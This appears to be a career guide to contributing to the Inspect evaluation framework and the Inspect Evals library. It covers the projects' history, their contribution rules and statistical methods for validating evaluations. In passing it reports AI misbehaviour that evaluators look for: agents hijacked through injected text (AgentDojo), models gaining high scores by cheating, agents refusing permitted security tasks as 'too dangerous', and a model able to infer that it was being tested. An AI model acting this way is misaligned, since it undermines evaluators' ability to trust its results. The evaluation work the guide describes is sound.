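# Contributing to Inspect and Inspect Evals as a route into AI evaluation jobs

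## What Inspect and Inspect Evals are and who runs them

An AI evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do. It needs a set of tasks, a way to run the model on them, and a scoring rule. Governments, AI companies and independent research groups use evaluations to find out, for example, whether a model can break into a computer system or will deceive the person using it. Inspect is an open-source Python framework for writing and running these tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, released Inspect in May 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. Inspect Evals is a separate library of ready-made evaluations written with Inspect.

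Engineers who want to work on AI safety are often told to build a public record by contributing to these projects, because professional evaluators use code that anyone can download. An outsider can therefore practise on the real tools before getting a job, and the work stays online for employers to read.

Some of this advice comes from employers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, advertised for an *Evaluations Engineer* until 3 January 2026 and suggested that applicants prepare by running existing evaluations from Inspect Evals and comparing models on the results. Applicants could do this without contributing any code. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, also curates *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a public document for newcomers that cites papers from February 2025. It suggests porting more benchmarks to Inspect, which means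 reimplementing tests published elsewhere. It also suggests a harder project, which is to choose a capability or tendency that a company's safety framework covers and design a new evaluation for it. Hobbhahn calls this project, not porting, "potentially the fastest way to demonstrate competence in evals".

Inspect and Inspect Evals each have a GitHub repository, which holds the project's files and their history. Anyone who finds a bug can open an issue, a public note describing the problem. To fix it, a contributor edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, which proposes the change. The project's maintainers review the pull request, usually ask for corrections, and merge it into the project once they are satisfied. The discussion normally stays public, so an employer can read the reviewer's objections and the contributor's replies as well as the code.

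Contributors can build a substantial record. One raised money for two months of work on Inspect through Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, and carried on for seven. The contributor's Manifund report, *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, lists 56 merged pull requests, including 28 to Inspect and 25 to Inspect Evals. Meridian Labs, which now develops Inspect with AISI, based one of its packages on part of this work.

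### An evaluation from question to log

The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* framework includes a small example based on "capture the flag", a computer security game in which the player has to find a short string of text, the flag, hidden on a computer.

The evaluation starts with a dataset. Each entry pairs an input with a target. Here the input is the text of one challenge, along with any files that belong on the computer, and the target is the flag.

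The solver is the code that takes the model from the input to an answer. In this example the solver is an agent, a loop in which the model reasons, takes an action, receives the result and continues. Its prompt describes the model as a capture-the-flag player that should explore the system and submit the flag. The solver also provides tools for running shell commands and Python code. If the model calls the shell tool to list the files in a folder, Inspect runs the command and returns the output. Whoever writes the evaluation also sets limits, in this case 30 messages and three attempts at an answer. A model with more attempts may well find more flags, though these limits are easy to overlook.

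The commands run in a sandbox, here a Docker container, which has its own files and programs and is isolated from the researcher's system. The sandbox limits the damage a model's code can do and lets every attempt start from the same state.

When the model submits an answer, the scorer checks it against the target. Here, the answer passes if it contains the flag. Free-text answers need more judgement. An older edition of UK AISI's *Inspect* has an example without tools, in which Hannah moves a sweater to the pantry after Noah has left and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, and then criticise its own answer. The scorer then has a model judge whether the reply matches the target, "pantry". By default, the model under test grades its own answer, but the evaluation's developer can choose another grader.

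The choice of scoring rule can change a published conclusion. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) scored the same recorded results from AgentDojo in several ways. AgentDojo tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent through text that the agent reads. Under the published rule, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o-mini. Under another documented rule, which accounts for whether the agent was also doing its ordinary job, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, so the two models swapped order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both rules. Qin and Tong treat the second rule as disputed.

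Finally, Inspect writes a log of the run, with the model's messages, its tool calls and the scores. A viewer lets the researcher open any single attempt and see why it failed. This matters because a low score can have a mundane cause. In *ReconBench*, Amanfu (2026) rebuilt a test of whether models can reconstruct signalling networks in heart cells, and traced the main failure to a mismatch in answer format rather than a gap in the models' reasoning. Long agent runs are harder to read. In October 2026 AISI released *Transect* (2026), a tool built with support from Meridian Labs that turns an agent's transcript into an interactive report.

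Qin and Tong also tried to reconstruct past claims for 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, but they lacked the evidence for 110 of them. Often the code for the task and the scorer was available, but not the original outputs or the grader's decisions, which logs would have preserved.

### Two projects that newcomers confuse

Inspect and Inspect Evals are easy to confuse, partly because their names are similar and both repositories sit under the same UK government account on GitHub. Inspect, whose Python package is inspect_ai, is a framework for running evaluations. It provides the agent loop, sandboxes, a log viewer and connections to more than 20 model providers, and is developed by AISI and Meridian Labs. Inspect Evals, whose package is inspect_evals, is a collection of tests that run on Inspect, such as Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in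 real software. A change to inspect_evals usually affects one test, while a change to inspect_ai can affect every evaluation written with Inspect.

Inspect Evals began in May 2024 as a handful of examples for the new Inspect framework, according to its *About the Register*. AISI officially launched the library in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. JJ Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that the library was created because organisations were each keeping their own implementations of the same benchmarks, duplicating work and not reviewing each other's code. Benchmarks for agents took especially long to set up, and the library let a user run one against any model with a single command. Allaire, who created Inspect at AISI, later became a founder at Meridian Labs.

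Inspect had more than 50 contributors at the time of Allaire's announcement and more than 240 by mid-2026, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Inspect Evals grew from more than 90 evaluations in September 2025 to more than 120 on 8 May 2026.

Readers will also see the figure "200+ evaluations", which can mean different things. By the library's own count in May 2026, its 120-odd implementations contained more than 200 separate tasks, because one implementation can hold several. The ARC science test, for instance, has an easy and a challenge version. The catalogue on Inspect's website, UK AISI's *Evals*, also includes tests from Inspect Harbor, a package that Meridian Labs maintains. The figure is therefore not the number of benchmarks that volunteers have ported to Inspect Evals.

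### Management and funding

For most of its history, Inspect Evals depended on a small team with short-term funding, an arrangement Arcadia Impact described in a 2025 funding request on Manifund. Arcadia Impact's AI Safety Engineering Taskforce (ASET), which also ran cohorts of volunteers, had managed the library under contract to AISI since January 2025. Matt Fisher joined ASET as a volunteer in July 2024 and became its main paid senior engineer on the project six months later. His volunteering led to paid work on evaluations, though he already had 20 years of software experience.

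ASET had asked AISI to raise its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but budget limits at AISI and a new requirement to include VAT in the contract reduced it to 1.2. Arcadia expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November 2025. It asked donors for a further $50,000 and got the full amount. Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda, another AI safety researcher, gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over in the long term.

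Much of the pressure came from reviewing other people's code. ASET aimed to respond to every pull request within three days. Without the extra money, it expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to meet its response targets reliably. The maintainers' attention was the project's scarcest resource and a large part of what it offered contributors, since a review from an experienced engineer is hard to get elsewhere. In May 2026 the library stopped accepting code for new evaluations and began listing evaluations that their authors keep in their own repositories.

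By then or soon afterwards, the named maintainer had changed too. In *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November 2026, Generality Labs describes itself as the library's maintainer and as a London-based nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating risks and mitigations in frontier AI. It credits AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute as contributors to the library's founding in 2024, and does not mention ASET. No public statement found so far confirms that ASET became Generality Labs, or explains when and how the work changed hands, though both are in London and have done the same job. An applicant describing who runs Inspect Evals can name ASET at Arcadia Impact for 2025 and Generality Labs for late 2026.

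### Who uses the tools

The career advice assumes that employers use this software. The most detailed account from an employer is Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, written before AISI changed its name in February 2025. Apollo had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. After a three-month trial of Inspect, it decided to retire that framework and build all new evaluations in Inspect.

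Apollo gave several reasons for a shared framework. Every evaluation group has to solve the same problems, such as running tasks at scale and building secure sandboxes, so solving them once saves effort. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its evaluations into the frameworks its partners used. With a common framework, teams can compare code and discuss their methods in the same terms. Apollo also supported open-source tools on principle.

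But Apollo would lose control over high-level design. Its own framework emphasized type safety (automatic checks that code passes the right kinds of data), which Inspect did not at the time. A general tool would also be more complex than one built for Apollo's needs, new features might arrive more slowly, and moving the old evaluations to Inspect could take weeks.

After the trial, Apollo chose Inspect partly for technical reasons. Inspect handled Apollo's existing work, and Apollo expected it to gain features that would have taken the company months to build. The responsiveness of Allaire's team also mattered a lot to Apollo. The team often answered complex questions within hours, and many features that Apollo asked for appeared the next morning.

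METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has built its evaluation platform on Inspect. UK AISI lists extensions from Anthropic, Hugging Face and the research group Transluce, among others. Inspect is therefore fairly widely used by professionals, but its popularity does not show how much weight employers give to contributions.

Most of the evidence on the use of Inspect Evals comes from Arcadia Impact's funding request, which includes statements from five AISI staff. Joe Skinner, of AISI's Cyber & Autonomous Systems team, called the library "core to the work I do as a researcher" because it keeps experiments consistent. Ole Jorgensen, of the Chem-Bio team, used it to test hypotheses about new models quickly. Art O'Cathain, a software engineer on the Core Technology team, said that bug reports and feature requests from the library's users had helped guide the development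 of Inspect, so an outsider's well-made bug report could influence the tools that AISI uses. There is less evidence that AISI's counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the library. Michael Schmatz of AISI wrote that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, but the request includes no statement from CAISI's own staff.

Arcadia collected these statements to support an appeal for money, so the praise needs some discounting. The complaints in the same document are more useful to a prospective contributor. Six people at AISI and two at CAISI had sent detailed feedback in September 2025. They reported that some evaluations crashed and others failed silently, for instance because a tool was badly configured or because a model had cheated to get a high score and nobody noticed. A new version of a Hugging Face library had stopped some evaluations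 from running. Users also wanted to change a scorer or a sandbox without editing the source code, and to run hundreds of copies in parallel. Because they could not fully trust the implementations, they were repeating checks that other users had already made.

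## Which contributions the projects accept now

Until May 2026, contributors to Inspect Evals usually ported a published benchmark and opened a pull request to add the code to the library. The UK AI Security Institute asked for such submissions when it launched the library, which already held evaluations from more than a dozen users. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the maintainers later organised volunteers into five-week cohorts to do the same work.

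The maintainers of Inspect Evals favoured well-established benchmarks that frontier models still found hard, especially those involving tools or several steps. They expected results for at least one frontier model to exist already, so that they could check whether the contributed version produced similar scores. They generally turned down evaluations that individuals had designed themselves, unless someone else had published or adopted them. These criteria were still in the project's *Technical Contribution Guide* in late May 2026. Newcomers learned to reproduce another group's test faithfully, but got little practice in deciding what to measure.

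### Why the library stopped taking new evaluations

The maintainers closed this route on 8 May 2026. Their Inspect Evals announcement describes two conflicts that had grown with the library.

One tradeoff was between stability and ease of use. Evaluations need to give the same results over time, which is easiest if each one always runs with the same versions of the libraries it depends on. But evaluations in a single package share one installation, so a user can't install two that need different versions of the same library. If the maintainers don't specify versions, a library update can break an evaluation. Containers or separate Python environments can keep the versions apart, but the maintainers thought this approach made the package too awkward to use and develop.

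The other conflict was between quality and accessibility. Users wanted evaluations they could trust, and the maintainers saw no easy way to guarantee this without thorough checks. But requiring those checks for every submission put a heavy burden on contributors, and the process could not keep up as the library grew.

Other open-source projects had faced the same problem. Helm, a tool for installing software on computing clusters, kept its installation packages, called charts, in a single repository. When that became too large, Helm's developers moved the charts to repositories run by each chart's author, and people now find them through a central catalogue, Artifact Hub. Inspect Evals adopted a similar design. Its existing evaluations remain in the package and run as before.

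### How to list an evaluation in the register

Authors who want to list an evaluation in the register, the library's list of outside evaluations, first build it in a public GitHub repository. Generality Labs provides an optional template with automated checks, the quality standards that the library used to enforce, and instructions for coding agents.

The repository has to meet four technical requirements:

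- It declares Inspect as a dependency, so that installing the evaluation also installs the framework.
- It marks each task with `@task`, a label that Inspect uses to find and run it.
- It includes a `pyproject.toml` file, which standard Python tools use to install the project.
- It pins external assets, so that any dataset or other file the evaluation downloads comes from a fixed version.

As of June 2026, the user guide for the Inspect Evals register listed only the first three. Authors should still pin their assets, because a change to a dataset hosted elsewhere could alter the scores even if the evaluation's code stays the same.

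The project's instructions also differ on how to submit. In the May announcement, the maintainers direct authors to open a "Register Eval Submission" issue. The June guide instead describes a pull request containing a short file, `eval.yaml`, with the evaluation's description, location and tasks, and optionally its results. A script turns this file into the listing's page. Before merging, a reviewer contacts anyone listed in the file as a maintainer of the evaluation. An outsider should probably start with the issue, because by late November the project accepted pull requests only from pre-approved contributors and had announced no exception for the register.

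The finished listing points to a pinned commit, one exact saved version of the author's code, which users download, install and run with Inspect. If the author later fixes a bug, the listing still points to the old code until someone updates it. Whoever updates the listing is vouching for the new version, and the guide suggests producing new results if the evaluation's behaviour has changed.

The register is also open to evaluations that the project would previously have rejected. It does not require prior publication, so someone who designs a new test can now apply to list it. Hobbhahn recommends designing a new test over porting an existing one.

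### What a listing certifies

Under the June 2026 guide, a submission goes through automated checks and then a review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The automated checks confirm that the `eval.yaml` file is valid, the repository is public, the pinned commit exists and the names do not clash with those of existing evaluations. Claude looks at the code itself. It checks that:

- each task is where the author says it is;
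- each task file uses Inspect and builds a task with a dataset and a scorer;
- the title and description match what the code does;
- the code does not mine cryptocurrency, steal credentials or run a model's code outside a proper sandbox.

Authors cannot override a failed automated check, but a maintainer can waive a block that Claude raises. Claude also flags evaluations that closely resemble existing ones, but they can still be listed.

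None of these checks establishes that an evaluation measures what its author claims, and one with a badly designed scorer could pass them all. According to the guide, authors should read the project's standards on scope, validity and scoring, but meeting them is not a condition of acceptance. Most quality test results are meant to inform users and do not block a submission. The maintainers have said they may add baseline standards later, or show an overall quality score.

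A listing is therefore weaker evidence of skill than a merged port used to be. Under the old system, an employer could assume that a reviewer had examined the implementation, but now the author has to supply that evidence. According to the guide, the README (the repository's introductory page) should cover the dataset, the scorer, any settings and how the author validated the evaluation. For a job applicant, this page may matter more than the listing.

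### Bug fixes and the pre-approval rule

When the register opened, newcomers could still fix evaluations already in the library. As of late May 2026, the maintainers welcomed bug fixes and updates from anyone, according to the contribution guide. A contributor would open an issue, assign it to themselves, make the change, add tests and run the evaluation on a few samples. If the change could affect results, they would also give the task a new version number. The maintainers said to expect a review within a couple of days.

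That route has since closed to most people. In a notice included with version 0.30.0, released on 23 November 2026, Generality Labs announced that the project accepts pull requests only from pre-approved contributors. It asks anyone else who finds a problem to open an issue and upload logs that demonstrate it, which the maintainers use to judge how serious the problem is and what caused it.

The rule took effect sometime between late May and 23 November. Generality Labs does not give a reason in the notice or explain how to get approval. A shortage of reviewers is a plausible reason, since the maintainers were already short of engineering time in 2025, but no public statement found so far confirms it. The notice invites "expressions of interest", so would-be contributors can ask about contributing.

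An issue that includes logs can still show a good deal of skill. In March 2026, the instructions for coding agents in Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* included scanning logs for wrongly formatted answers, refusals, successes achieved by cheating, and outside causes such as network faults. A useful issue identifies the affected samples, explains the cause and shows that the problem recurs. The maintainers may then write the fix themselves, in which case the public record contains the newcomer's diagnosis but none of their code.

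### Rules on AI-written code

Inspect Evals encourages but does not require contributors to use coding agents. Under the May 2026 guide, a human must review and test all AI-written production code before submitting it. An agent may open a pull request only as a draft, and the contributor must review it before marking it as ready.

The maintainers accept AI-written code and documentation that meets their standards, but contributors must write their own replies to comments from humans. The maintainers do not want to talk to an unlabelled AI. An AI may write the initial description of a pull request and answer comments labelled as AI-generated, such as those from an automated review. The maintainers promise to label their own AI-generated comments too.

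This policy makes the review discussion more useful to an employer. An employer can learn less about a contributor from polished code when an agent may have written most of it. The contributor's own answer to a reviewer's objection is better evidence that they understand the change.

### Inspect and its extensions

Inspect has a different team from Inspect Evals, so the pre-approval rule does not automatically apply to it. Inspect is under active development. UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records a release on 31 October with new features and several bug fixes. One fix corrected a fault in which an agent that reached its limit ended the whole sample instead of only its own run. Fixing such a problem requires a good understanding of how Inspect runs agents.

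Outsiders have contributed to Inspect before, including the Manifund grant recipient. It is unclear whether AISI and Meridian Labs now require approval or an accepted issue before a contribution, as no current public rule has turned up. It is safer for a newcomer to check the repository's instructions and ask in an issue before spending a week on a feature.

Extensions avoid this uncertainty because anyone can publish one without permission. An extension is a separate Python package that adds features to Inspect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Extensions* describes packages that connect Inspect to new model providers, sandboxes or storage systems, and others that control which tool calls a model may make. Another type, called a hook, runs code at set points in an evaluation, and could for instance send each sample's scores to an online dashboard as soon as the sample ends. Once a user installs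 the package, Inspect finds it automatically.

A simple hook may need only a few lines of code, but a new type of sandbox has to start containers, run commands in them, move files in and out, and clean up even if the user interrupts the run. Building one is close to the infrastructure work that evaluation teams do.

The UK AI Security Institute's public catalogue, *Inspect Extensions*, includes packages for cybersecurity evaluations and for research on controlling AI systems. It is not clear how an author gets a package added. Newcomers can also contribute to an existing extension. Inspect WandB, for example, connects Inspect to the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases. As of June 2026, its developers called it a young project and said they were "very open" to feature requests and pull requests. They ask contributors to add tests and to record new features and significant fixes in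 the changelog.

### METR's tools and task bounty

METR used to run its evaluations on its own software, Vivaria, a web application for setting up tasks, running agents on them and examining each step. In an undated notice in the *Vivaria* documentation, METR announces a move to Inspect and recommends that new projects use it too. Vivaria is still available, but METR is winding down work on new features. Older career advice to learn Vivaria is therefore out of date.

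METR now develops Hawk, an open-source platform that runs Inspect evaluations in the cloud. A user lists the tasks, agents and models in a file, and Hawk runs every combination. The basic example in METR's *Running Evaluations* runs a set of short Python problems from Inspect Evals on GPT-4o mini, so the same evaluation code works in both Inspect Evals and Hawk.

Hawk accepts outside code, with conditions. As of December 2026, METR's *Contributing* guide requires an accepted issue before a pull request, unless the contributor is on a METR team with repository access or on a list of qualified contributors. Contributors must also sign their commits cryptographically and explain what alternatives they considered, how they tested the change, which AI tools they used and what those tools found when reviewing it.

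Contributors can run the whole Hawk platform on their own machine, which METR says is enough to test most changes to the part that runs evaluations. A full deployment can be harder to set up because it creates about 460 resources on Amazon's cloud service, according to METR's *Deploying Hawk on AWS*, and a new Amazon account may not have enough computing quota for it.

METR also used to pay outsiders to design tasks. Its *Introduction* to task development describes a bounty of $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete an accepted task. METR paid out more than $100,000 before it closed the programme to new submissions on 18 November 2024.

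Bounty work was a poor way to build a public record because METR told participants not to post details of their tasks online. If a task enters a model's training data, a good score may show only that the model has memorised the answer. The same concern applies to the register, which requires a public repository. Jay, then head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, suggested that anyone planning to publish an evaluation ask whether they would be happy for frontier AI companies to train on it. An author might be happy for them to train on a test of moral reasoning, but prefer to keep advanced mathematics questions private and publish something else as a work sample.

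### The routes compared

The dates in this table show when the stated access was last known to apply, or when a route closed.

| Route | Current access | Skill shown | Public trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a port to Inspect Evals | Closed on 8 May 2026 | Reproducing a published benchmark and responding to review | Earlier pull requests remain visible |
| Listing an evaluation in the register | Open; instructions differ on whether to use an issue or a pull request (June 2026) | Designing or porting, packaging and documenting an evaluation | The author's repository and a listing |
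| Fixing code in Inspect Evals | Pre-approved contributors only (23 November 2026) | Debugging and testing | Pull request and review |
| Reporting a fault in Inspect Evals | Open to anyone with logs that show the problem (23 November 2026) | Reading logs and diagnosing failures | Issue and discussion |
| Changing Inspect itself | Active project (31 October 2026); rules for outsiders unclear | Engineering on a widely used framework | Pull request and review |
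| Publishing an Inspect extension | Open; no permission needed | Designing and maintaining a tool | The author's own package |
| Contributing to Inspect WandB | Open (June 2026) | Working on a small shared codebase | Pull request and review |
| Contributing to Hawk | Accepted issue needed first for most outsiders (December 2026) | Cloud infrastructure and web development | Issue, pull request and review |
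| METR task bounty | Closed on 18 November 2024 | Designing tasks for AI agents | Little or none, since tasks had to stay private |

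## How volunteers were taught to build and check an evaluation

Authors who list an evaluation in the register must show that it works themselves. The maintainers of Inspect Evals used to teach their volunteer cohorts how to do this. The fullest account of the training is *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (July 2025), by Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who all worked at Arcadia Impact at the time. Their volunteers were porting existing evaluations, but the same checks apply to evaluations that authors keep in their own repositories.

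### The five-week cohorts

ASET, Arcadia's engineering taskforce, ran five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers, each under one technical project manager. After a week of onboarding, each contributor wrote a Benchmark Development Plan for a port of an existing evaluation. The plan set out what the port would cover, how it would run and score the model, and how the contributor would verify the result. The project manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan before coding began, so that the port would measure what the original evaluation was meant to measure. Both then reviewed a draft pull request. Finally, the contributor submitted the finished pull request with an evaluation report giving models' scores on the port.

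Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, a guide that the project now labels "legacy", has a long list of questions to answer when planning a port, such as which part of the dataset to use, what a model would score by guessing at random, and whether models could have seen the questions in training. The guide also recommends logging each design decision, with the reason for it and its likely effect on the results. For example, if a paper does not give its exact prompt, the contributor has to choose one, and a reviewer who later sees an odd score can look up that choice.

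No public record found so far gives the cohorts' dates or the total number of participants. Volunteers were at work by July 2024, when Matt Fisher joined ASET, and Allaire wrote in November 2024 that AISI had worked with Arcadia "over the past few months", but the five-week format may not have existed yet. Joe Hardie, Arcadia's co-director, told the interviewer Gergő Gaspar that the first run was mostly people the team knew and had invited to apply. Many were experienced software engineers who had never worked in AI safety. By July 2025 ASET was running cohorts periodically, and the library held more than 70 evaluations. People outside the cohorts had written some of these, so the number of volunteers ASET trained can't be worked out from that total.

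There is no sign that a cohort is running as of December 2026. The library stopped taking ports in May, and Generality Labs does not mention cohorts in its November release notice. Arcadia did recruit for the *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort*, but that was for unpaid, part-time policy research. Newcomers who want the benefit of a cohort now have to find their own reviewer, preferably one who will read the plan as well as the code.

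### Choosing an evaluation

ASET kept a roadmap of candidate evaluations, listing each one's difficulty score and the capabilities it covered. The maintainers gave priority to areas where the library had few tests. They found candidates in AI companies' technical reports, a newsletter about evaluations and suggestions from users.

The maintainers preferred tests with tools and several steps, but in the methodology guide they advised contributors to start with simple question-and-answer tests. These have fewer parts that can break and usually include enough questions to produce meaningful statistics. In the same guide, the maintainers told contributors to look for an existing implementation they could adapt, and to credit its authors.

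Someone designing a new test has no published version to copy, so they need other criteria. AISI's Autonomous Systems team, which tested what AI agents could do on their own, wrote some for outsiders who wanted to submit evaluations to its private collection. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (Black, Arbeid and colleagues) recommends a task that is possible in principle but hard for current models, and that will probably stay hard for the next 12 to 24 months. The task should measure one capability, without a strict answer format that lowers the score for unrelated reasons. The standard also advises asking an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it much easier than an outsider would expect.

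Some people in AI safety object to building public evaluations. They argue that most evaluations advance AI capabilities more than safety, because a company that can measure its model's performance at frontier mathematics can also work to improve it. Jay Bailey, the library's technical lead, thought the argument had some merit. In response to it, Bailey asked authors whether they would be happy for companies to train on their test. Bailey also asked whether what people learn from a test, such as one in mathematics, justifies advancing capabilities.

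Bailey's question covers two problems. The first is contamination, when models memorise answers they saw in training. Black and colleagues require a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether a test has ended up in training data. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for an international group of government evaluation bodies, also proposes keeping part of each dataset private. The second problem is that a good test of a dangerous skill may help a company make its models better at that skill, and neither measure addresses this. This is less of a concern for ports, since the original test is usually public already, although a version that runs with one command is easier to optimise against.

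### Testing the code and reading the logs

The maintainers followed the Autonomous Systems standard when they tested contributions. Any custom tool or scorer needed unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. A contributor might test a scorer that looks for a hidden flag by giving it the right flag, the right flag with a stray space, a wrong flag and an empty answer, and checking that it marks each one correctly. If the evaluation downloaded a dataset, another test had to confirm that the download still worked.

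An evaluation can pass all its unit tests and still be broken as a whole, so contributors also ran it from end to end. Black and colleagues require a log showing that a frontier model or a human has completed at least one question, or one in each category if the evaluation has several. Otherwise a score of zero could mean that the task is impossible. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* adds an easy check called a gold solver, a small program that submits the known correct answers. If the gold solver does not get full marks, the evaluation has a fault.

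Contributors then read the logs. In the cohorts, volunteers worked in pairs and tested each other's ports on part of the data. They looked for broken tools, which make a model seem less capable than it is, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) give a good example of what this reading can reveal. They ran the Inspect Evals version of Cybench, which has 40 cybersecurity challenges, ten times, and the model did worse than they expected. When they read some of the low-scoring attempts, they found that the agent had sometimes refused to carry out key steps, calling them "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The score therefore partly measured the model's willingness to do the tasks. They then searched the logs for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". This search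 found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. They concluded that they needed a more sophisticated scanner, such as one that uses a language model to read the transcripts.

Nobody can read every log of a large run, and a random selection may miss the interesting ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut, and attempts that ended close to a limit on messages or tokens. Another warning sign is a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. They also describe a fault in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests. Its error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark", from which the model could infer that it was being tested.

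If a language model scores the answers, the contributor has to check its scores too. In the best-practice guide, the maintainers suggest comparing them with 50 to 100 human ratings, or with ratings from a stronger model. Ordinary error bars do not show whether the scoring model consistently scores the wrong kind of answer too high.

By 2026 the maintainers had written much of this into Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, which required an overall quality review, an analysis of the logs for each model, and a report on whether the evaluation's name, dataset and scoring fit what its author claimed it measured. The project no longer enforces the checklist, but an author can still complete it and publish the results.

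### Matching the published score

The last check on a port was to run frontier models on it and compare their scores with the published ones. Abbas and colleagues expected a match within 5% and investigated any larger difference. Mismatches were fairly common, often because the original authors had not published details such as the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. Some reference implementations also had bugs, so a port could match the published score by reproducing a mistake.

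The rule can also fail because of chance. Suppose that a model's true accuracy on a large benchmark is 60%, that the published score is exactly right, and that the 5% means percentage points. A contributor tests a faithful port on 100 questions chosen at random. The standard error, which describes how far such a score typically falls from the true value, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049

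or 4.9 points. Here p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. The band of 5 points either side is therefore only about one standard error wide in each direction, and by the usual normal approximation the port misses it about 31% of the time. (The exact figure is 26% if a gap of exactly 5 points counts as a match, and 36% if it does not.) A bad port can pass as well. If a bug lowers the true accuracy to 52%, the score still lands inside the band about 27% of the time.

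The contributor needs about 370 questions to get a 95% margin of error of 5 points, which could be expensive. Abbas and colleagues told contributors to run the whole dataset where they could, but many used a random subset, with a maximum of $100 or 10–20% of the data. Inspect Evals' *Make an Evaluation Report* later set a much smaller budget of up to $5 per model, and it treats fewer than 20 questions as too few. With 20 questions, the standard error is about 11 points, and a faithful port would miss the 5-point band roughly 65% of the time. A mismatch on a run that small is a reason to run more questions before looking for a bug.

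The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in some benchmarks they are not. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French often fails it in German too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error for Anthropic models on MGSM of 0.86 points if all 2,500 questions are treated as independent, and 1.62 points if the translations of each problem are treated as a group.

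### How many times to ask each question

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so contributors may run several epochs, or passes over the same set. Abbas and colleagues had a procedure for deciding how many. They took 100 random questions, ran the model on them for 10 epochs, and used the results in a rule from Miller:

E[σ_i²]/K ≪ Var(x̄)

- σ_i² is the variance of the model's score on question i from one attempt to the next.
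- E[σ_i²] is the average of that variance over all the questions.
- K is the number of epochs.
- x̄ is the model's average score on a single question over its epochs, and Var(x̄) is how much these averages vary from question to question.
- The sign ≪ means "is much smaller than".

The rule works because the uncertainty in a benchmark score comes from both random variation between the model's attempts and the choice of questions. Running more epochs averages out the variation between attempts, but it repeats the same questions, so it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Once the first source is much smaller than the second, extra epochs mostly waste money.

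Miller considers a case where questions are marked right or wrong and their difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. The average variance within a question is then 1/6 and the variance between questions is 1/12, so the number of epochs, K, should be well above 2. Running four epochs instead of one halves the variance of the overall score. On 100 questions, that reduces the standard error from 5.0 points to about 3.5, but adding more epochs could not bring it below 2.9.

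When an evaluation runs 100 questions for ten epochs, Miller's method is to average the scores for each question, then calculate the standard error across the 100 averages. A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 scores as independent, which makes the standard error far too small. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more consistent, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between questions.

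Epochs are more useful when checking a port on exactly the same questions as the published result, because most of the noise then comes from luck on each attempt.

### Comparing two models

Evaluation reports usually cover several models, and readers naturally want to know which is best. Suppose that models A and B each answer the same 100 questions once:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
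| A right | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| A wrong | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A leads by 7 points. The simplest way to judge the lead is to treat the two scores as unrelated and combine their standard errors, √(SE_A² + SE_B²). This gives the lead a standard error of about 7.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from −6.7 to +20.7.

But the scores are related, because both models tend to succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones. A paired analysis accounts for this by taking the difference between their scores on each question: +1 for the 12 that only A got right, −1 for the 5 that only B got right, and 0 for the other 83. The standard deviation of these differences is about 0.41. Dividing it by √100 gives a standard error of 4.1 points, which narrows the interval to between −1.0 and +15.0. The paired method needs no extra model runs, only the score on each question.

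Both intervals include zero, so the models may be equally good, but a 10-point lead for A would also fit the data. According to Miller's sample-size formula, the contributor would need about 270 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 7 points at the usual 5% significance level, assuming the models keep disagreeing at the same rate.

A reviewer who reads this can see that the contributor can tell a result from noise and has not declared a winner too early. The reviewer can also use the four counts to redo the calculation. The best logs to read next are those for the 17 questions on which the models disagreed. If B gave the right answer in the wrong format on most of the 12 questions where only A was scored correct, the scorer needs fixing before anyone runs more questions.

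The table in the project's standard report gives each model's score, the standard error and the difference from the published result, but not the paired difference between models. The script that produces the report saves only the header of each log, without the individual answers. To let others check a comparison, contributors have to add the four counts themselves or publish the full logs.

The statistics can't show whether the comparison was fair, because one prompt may suit model A better than model B. Trying every reasonable prompt on every model would cost too much, so Abbas and colleagues ran all the models without tuning the prompts for any of them. They acknowledged that this could still favour some models over others.

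## How evaluation employers judge public contributions

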